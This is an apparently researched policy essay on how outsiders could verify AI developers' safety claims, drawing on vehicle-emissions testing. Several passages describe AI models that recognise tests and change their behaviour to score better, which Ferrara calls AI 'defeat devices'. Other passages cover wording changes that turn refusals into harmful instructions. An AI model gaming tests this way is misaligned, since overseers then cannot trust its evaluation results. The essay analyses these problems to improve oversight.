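The ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that unknowingly reported a wrong result because its model had recognised the test would therefore probably not be fined. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would be a harder case, because it was accurate but hid how close the company's private estimate was. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and proving that a statement is misleading usually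 requires an independent measurement or the company's internal records.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect a researcher for what they tell METR. That is the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

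New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, does not require anyone to repeat a developer's tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. According to her announcement, large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours; California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

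### Early access for the US government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so companies are formally free to refuse.

Refusing could be risky for a developer, because the Commerce Department has a separate power over exports and has used it. On 12 June it invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis called the outcome a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Neither the order, which invites developers to cooperate, nor export law, which puts pressure on them to do so, sets a public standard that a model must meet.

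The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs, how long it spends on them, or whether its results agree with those in the system cards. Government testers may well hold some of the best independent evidence on American models, but customers can't use it to decide whether to believe a published refusal rate.

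In August 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, to give the companies feedback on safety. The British institute has also tested models from several developers before release. The US agreements provide for joint research and don't set a standard that a model has to meet.

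### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated all twelve against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two criteria concern whether outsiders will repeat the developer's work, one for tests of what a model can do and the other for attempts to break its safeguards.

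| Developer | Outsiders repeat capability tests | Outsiders repeat safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| G42, Cohere | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA, Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are scores for the written promise, not the share of tests that outsiders repeat. A score of 50% means that the framework addresses the point moderately well, 10% that it barely mentions it, and 0% that it does not mention it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI left themselves free to decide whether to involve outsiders in capability tests.

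All twelve companies' frameworks scored 0% on promising to let outsiders write their findings independently and without suppression. The EU Code is better on this point because it lets evaluators control whether their findings are published, though existing confidentiality agreements still apply. Companies that signed the Code have therefore accepted a term in Europe that none of them had offered in its own framework.

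G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for outside audits and 0% for repeated capability tests. It promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. An auditor could confirm that G42 ran every planned test without learning whether any of the scores were right. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the ratings, had helped G42 write its framework.

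A rating based on a company's documents can miss what the company does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside testers more access than their low scores suggest, while xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. The ratings are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's rating covers its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

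The newest international commitment, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is weaker than the EU Code. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore honour the Call without commissioning any outside tests if it judged that none were appropriate.

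### Proposals before the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
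|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most for outside testers, because a company could not dismiss a government evaluator as it can dismiss METR. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act's regulator might have test results but no agreed threshold for failing a model.

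Dario Amodei published a similar plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic already has METR's staff in its offices, so a rule requiring evaluators there would cost it little extra. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small firms, but not a mid-sized company just above it. The accusation fits some parts of the plan poorly, since a power to block training would apply to Anthropic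 too. Regulators could also come to depend on companies for information and staff, whoever proposed the law.

Another objection is that outside testing causes delay. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in less than ten weeks, so a four-week outside test that began only when the model was finished would have taken up more than two fifths of its time as the newest version. Testing can overlap with the developer's final work, as SecureBio's did, but then the tested model may differ from the one that goes on sale. Developers not covered by the law would not have to wait. Delay also weakens the laws, because models can change many times before the rules take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, and about eight generations of models could be released in that time if each were replaced as quickly as Fable 5.1.

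Opponents of an approval law can also point to June 2026, when the government took two models off the market under rules that outsiders still cannot read in full. An approval law would make such decisions more common. Unless it also required the regulator to publish its tests and reasons, the public would have to trust the regulator's results instead of the developer's.

The security objection to outside testing is that a model's weights, or a version that answers dangerous questions, could be stolen from any outsider who has them. Under the EU Code, which accounts for this risk, testing can take place on a company's premises or on hardware it supplies. This keeps the weights in fewer places but makes it easier for the company to watch the test, unless the law can require it to turn off its logs.

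## Which lessons from vehicle testing carry over to AI?

People who design rules for AI testing often borrow from older industries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the American car industry as an example. Outsiders there check whether cars meet legal standards and whether makers' claims, including published fuel figures, are true. Cars and AI models differ in five ways that affect whether the same checks would work for AI.

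| Feature | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Litres per 100 km, grams per km | None for harm |
| Who can test the product | Anyone who can buy or rent one | Anyone can question most models, but usually with the safeguards on |
| Change after testing | A design usually stays on sale for years | Leading developers release a model about every two months |
| What matters | Average fuel use, or staying under a limit | Often the worst case |
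| Measuring use | A meter records fuel and distance | Someone, or another model, has to read private conversations |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors must at least be able to send a model their own questions and see the answers. This access protects the developer's trade secrets, and the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves. They accept that it cannot show what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Testers also can't be sure which model is answering. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model without notice when their servers are overloaded.

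Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give the figure of two months between releases in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, and conclude that a test result should apply only to the version and use that the tester examined. An AI result can be out of date before the tester finishes writing the report, whereas a car's fuel-economy figure stays useful for as long as the design is on sale.

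Average fuel use is the right thing to measure because multiplying it by distance gives the total fuel burned. An average is much less useful for judging a danger that needs only one success, such as help with a pathogen. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Repeated testing is easier for AI than for cars, because a tester can run thousands of attempts at once and change a single word between them, while a car has to stand with its engine off for at least 12 hours before EPA's standard emissions test.

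### Volkswagen's software and learned behaviour

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that some AI models already contain the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. Under Ferrara's definition, a model has a defeat device if something in the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, the model's behaviour changes in response in a way that nobody has declared, and the change makes the test result look better. A model that openly refuses a harmful request does not qualify. The definition does not require intent, so it covers behaviour that a model picked up in training. The American legal definition of a defeat device, quoted in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020), does not mention intent either. It covers a device that weakens emission controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet.

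Ferrara thinks AI law could copy several parts of emissions enforcement: compulsory comparisons of behaviour in tests and in use, penalties for failing them, a right for outsiders to bring cases, and liability without proof of fault. But Ferrara would apply that liability to devices somebody built, and leaves open how the law should treat a model that learned by itself to behave differently in tests, which is the more likely case in AI. The definition of a defeat device is also very broad. It covers both memorised benchmark answers and models that recognise tests, although new questions would solve the first problem and not necessarily the second.

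The gap between tested and on-road fuel use in Europe grew mostly without defeat devices. Carmakers ran a test they knew in advance, benefited from a low fuel figure and faced no correction when road use differed. AI developers are in much the same position, so the comparison with cars does not depend on defeat devices.

### Crash tests and changes of wording

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) rejects the comparison between vehicle testing and AI testing. Engineers understand what causes damage in a crash, so they can expect a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h to protect them at lower speeds too. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good result on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

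A model's safety score can depend on how the test is worded. Researchers took 160 harmful requests from a published safety benchmark and worded the surrounding instructions in 20 ways without changing the requests. They gave every version to 11 open-weight models and had another model grade the 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by 20%. Changing a few characters, such as capital letters, could turn a refusal into detailed instructions. Some of this variation was chance, and for a typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of wordings compared differed significantly. The models were also fairly small, so the largest commercial models' scores may vary less.

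Crash tests are an unusually favourable example of vehicle testing. Emissions tests never guaranteed how a car would perform on the road, as Volkswagen's diesels showed. Regulators responded by measuring cars in more conditions, which they could do without fully understanding how emissions form. AI testers can similarly word each request in many ways and publish the full range of scores. This gives a fair picture of how a model responds to ordinary users, whose wording varies widely. It is less useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who will keep rewording a request until one version works.

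### Cotra's objection to auditing now

Cotra thinks talk of auditing AI companies has started too early. Her argument is about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. The risk is hard to estimate even a few months ahead, because AI may suddenly speed up its own development. No company has published claims that cover all the important questions, and the existing claims are too general for an auditor to confirm or refute.

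Cotra concludes that outsiders should work like scientists for now, proposing explanations, looking for evidence in many different ways and publishing as much of it as they can. That work could lead to shared technical standards for auditors to enforce. Cotra has an interest in the argument because her employer, METR, does this kind of investigation, but *Frontier AI Auditing* had made a similar point in January. It found that outside testers mostly make their own measurements, partly because companies' claims are too vague to check. It proposes auditing companies against good practice as well as their own claims, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by claiming very little.

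The history of vehicle testing supports Cotra's warning. Europe had a standard fuel test for decades, but it was not designed to measure fuel use, and many misleading figures would have passed even a strict audit. An AI standard adopted too early could also let misleading results pass an audit.

Her objection is much weaker for claims that are already specific. An outsider with the right access could now repeat Anthropic's refusal test of Fable 5.1 or its browser-attack test of Mythos 5.1. Refusal rates, jailbreak tests and many capability scores are therefore ready for the kinds of checks used on cars, but general assurances about control are not. Waiting also has a drawback, since developers have little reason to make their claims precise if nobody plans to check them.

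Six designs from vehicle testing and auditing could be applied to the specific claims. They affect different parts of the gap.

| Design | Replication gap | Test-to-use gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random retests | Narrows it | No effect |
| Secret or changing tests | Little effect | Narrows the part due to recognising or preparing for the test |
| Testers assigned and paid from a common fund | Narrows the part due to bias | No effect |
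| Published test settings | Lets outsiders measure it | No direct effect |
| Measurement in use | No effect | Reveals its size |
| Automatic correction | Removes it from the official figure if retests supply the correction | Reduces it if data from use supply the correction |

### Random retests and the size of the penalty

EPA repeats 10 to 15% of carmakers' certification tests, according to its *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, though it has elsewhere put the figure at 15 to 20%. Staff look at each carmaker's result before deciding whether to repeat the test, so the selection is not purely random. Under the federal rule for fuel figures, eCFR's *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, EPA tests the car again, up to four times, if its result disagrees with the carmaker's. If the results still don't agree, EPA rejects that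 test car. It can also reject all of the carmaker's fuel data until the carmaker has explained the discrepancy.

A regulator could pick claims at random from an AI developer's published system card, and the developer would then have to provide the prompts, settings and exact model. Repeating a refusal test would be easy, but repeating a trial in which experts plan a biological attack could take months. The tester would also need a version of the model without safeguards and a secure place to run it. Staff are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time people working on the safety of advanced models.

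Retesting a small share of claims can deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a regulator retests a share f of claims and catches a false one with probability d. A developer that weighs only money will be honest if

f × d × penalty > gain from the false claim

With f = 0.15 and d = 0.8, the chance of getting caught is 0.12, so the penalty must be more than 8.3 times the gain. If the developer also loses the gain when it is caught, a penalty of 7.3 times the gain is enough.

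The value of d depends on the size of the lie. Epoch AI's rerun of the science test GPQA Diamond could detect an exaggeration of 7.5 points 80% of the time, which is the d of 0.8 used here. It would have detected an exaggeration of 2.5 points only about 15% of the time, and the penalty would then have to exceed 44 times the gain. A test with more questions would detect small lies more often.

Existing penalties look very different when measured this way. The figures below are based on the same 12% chance of getting caught, although none of these laws requires a regulator to retest 15% of claims.

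| Maximum penalty | Largest gain it would outweigh |
|---|---|
| $1 million per violation (California's AI law) | $120,000 |
| €600 million for misleading the Commission (EU AI Act, company with a turnover of €20 billion) | €72 million |
| €30,000 per car (EU vehicle law) | €3,600 per car |

The last penalty covers defeat devices and false declarations, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect*. It would exceed almost anything a maker could save on one car. California's penalty would be less than the commercial value of releasing a leading model even a day earlier, though a developer caught lying would also lose customers' trust.

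This arithmetic applies only when the developer knows the claim is false and is deciding whether to publish it. If the developer makes an honest error, for example because its grader missed harmful replies or its model recognised the test, the threat of a fine will not change the number it publishes. A retester who copies the same faulty test will probably get the same answer, so d is close to zero. The law could instead punish every wrong figure, whether or not the developer knew it was wrong. Developers would then have a reason to check their tests more carefully, but also to publish fewer and vaguer results.

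### Secret and changing tests

A week after announcing Volkswagen's violations, EPA (2015) told carmakers that it might add tests to the standard ones, using any driving pattern and conditions that a car could reasonably meet in normal use. It did not reveal which ones it would choose, and engineers cannot easily tune a car to a test they have not seen. California's regulators had already used nonstandard tests to show that Volkswagen's recall was inadequate.

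An AI tester can keep some questions private, reword others and change the cues that might reveal a test. Ferrara proposes varying one kind of cue at a time, such as the question's format or the user's supposed identity, and looking for a sudden change in the model's behaviour. Ferrara has not yet run this procedure on commercial models.

Secrecy also has disadvantages. Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, so they have to trust the tester. The questions often pass through the developer's own computers, where someone could read them in the logs. Changing the test makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

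A secret test can also measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. The benchmarks gave different weights to abilities such as coding, safety and communication, and customers had their own priorities. Withholding the questions and weights brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. The researchers chose the market's rules and present the results as ideas to test, not as predictions. Even so, a regulator that hides its questions should probably also check that they reflect what users need.

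### A common fund for testers

In Gujarat, auditors reported far fewer false readings when the factories no longer chose or paid them and others repeated some of their measurements. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. The law would require companies to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the testers. A company could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Testers would be paid for finishing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the money would be set aside for repeat tests that neither the company nor the original tester could block.

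Kalkar and colleagues point to credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues take the idea of compulsory fees partly from American drug regulation, where companies have paid since 1992 for the government to review their trial results. This shows that an industry can finance its own regulator, but the companies still run the trials, so the fees are a model for paying AI testers rather than for repeating tests.

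Aviation shows the risk of a regulator leaving too much checking to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. The staff who checked parts on the regulator's behalf were Boeing employees. In an internal survey, 39% reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

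An outside tester can have a similar conflict if it also sells other services to the company it tests. Enron paid its auditor $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting before its accounting fraud came to light. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar AI testers from selling advice to the companies they test.

The main obstacle is that a fund needs a law and several institutions, most of which don't exist. A lottery like Gujarat's would also work badly in a field with so few experts, because it might send a hacking specialist to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Kalkar and colleagues would have testers bid for each job and rotate the work among those qualified. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would gain from compulsory funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend any payment model yet, because there is little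 evidence on which works best. It suggests that insurers might be good funders, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, which may provide more evidence.

### Published test settings

Once a car is on sale in the United States, EPA publishes its fuel and emission results and the non-confidential parts of the maker's application. EPA's *Data on Cars used for Testing Fuel Economy* explains that the data come from both EPA's own laboratory and the makers. EPA could catch Hyundai and Kia because it knew the makers' resistance values, which outsiders in Europe could rarely see under the old fuel test there.

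The AI equivalent of a vehicle's test settings is a list of the model's exact version, safeguards, tools, computing limit, number of attempts and grading rule. Publishing this list takes little effort and rarely helps an attacker. Publishing the test questions is riskier, because models may learn the answers in training and some questions about weapons are themselves dangerous. A developer could publish the settings and give the questions only to approved testers.

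The developer and the tester should also agree in advance on how large a difference between their results matters. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test in which, as in court, a presumption stands unless the evidence overturns it. Lawmakers have to decide whether to presume that the developer's claim is true or make the developer prove it. American car rules already set a tolerance. When a maker has to repeat its own fuel test, a difference of 3% or more requires another test, unless the maker accepts the worse figure.

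Applying that 3% tolerance to refusal rates would be a mistake. If a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 98% to 95.1%, the relative change is just under 3%, but the model lets through 4.9 harmful requests in every 100 instead of 2. A tolerance for safety results should therefore apply to the failure rate.

### Measuring ordinary use

Fuel meters in European cars showed how far official fuel-consumption figures were from consumption on the road, though this has not yet narrowed the gap. Drug regulators also keep collecting evidence after approval. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that early trials can hardly predict every side effect, or what happens when doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose it was not approved for. Reports from use can improve later tests. After an American database of medical-device failures showed that some devices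 worked worse for certain racial groups, new guidelines called for fairer representation in trials.

An AI developer could take a random sample of conversations, count the harmful replies and publish the rate, and an outsider could check the count. This would intrude on privacy more than monitoring cars does, because a grader usually has to read a conversation to judge it, while a car's total fuel use and distance reveal little about where its owner went. Software inside the company could read the conversations and release only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the software. Nobody can collect a representative sample of conversations with open-weight models, because people run them on their own computers.

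Random samples will also miss most of the rare and serious cases. Incident reports can include some of them, but readers can't calculate an incident rate unless the developer also publishes how many people used the model and for what. A developer with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one.

### Correcting the official figure

The United States has corrected fuel figures by retesting individual cars and by changing the method for every car at once. When EPA retests a car and its result agrees well enough with the maker's, EPA's number still becomes the official one. EPA's *Motor vehicles; fuel economy labeling* proposed new methods for 2008 models that would lower most cars' city mileage figures by 10 to 20%. In 2005 the magazine Consumer Reports had found the labels off by an average of 10.3% compared with its own tests. It found them more accurate in 2016, according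 to Automotive Fleet's *EPA Fuel Economy Labels Now More Accurate* (2016).

Europe is still studying whether to correct carmakers' average CO2 figures using data from real driving. Britain kept the EU rule after leaving the EU, and its version of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) schedules the feasibility study for 2027.

Unlike a fine, a correction also works on honest errors, because nobody has to prove that the developer knew its figure was wrong. Developers also gain little from exaggerating if a better measurement will soon replace their number. For AI, the system card could replace the developer's result with the tester's and list the test settings each used. Retests could already provide these corrections for refusal rates and many capability scores. Correcting for ordinary use would have to wait until someone can measure it. A single correction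 for all models would hide the differences between them.

Regulators would also have to decide which result to use when two sound tests disagree. They could use the worse one, following the American rule that lets a carmaker avoid another test by accepting the worse figure. For AI, that would be the lower refusal rate or the higher score for a dangerous ability. If an outsider with better tools measured a higher score for a dangerous ability than the developer did, the outsider's score would become the official one. Always taking the worse of two results makes a model look slightly more dangerous than it is. With two independent errors of 2.7 points each, typical of Epoch's science test, the bias would average about 1.5 points.
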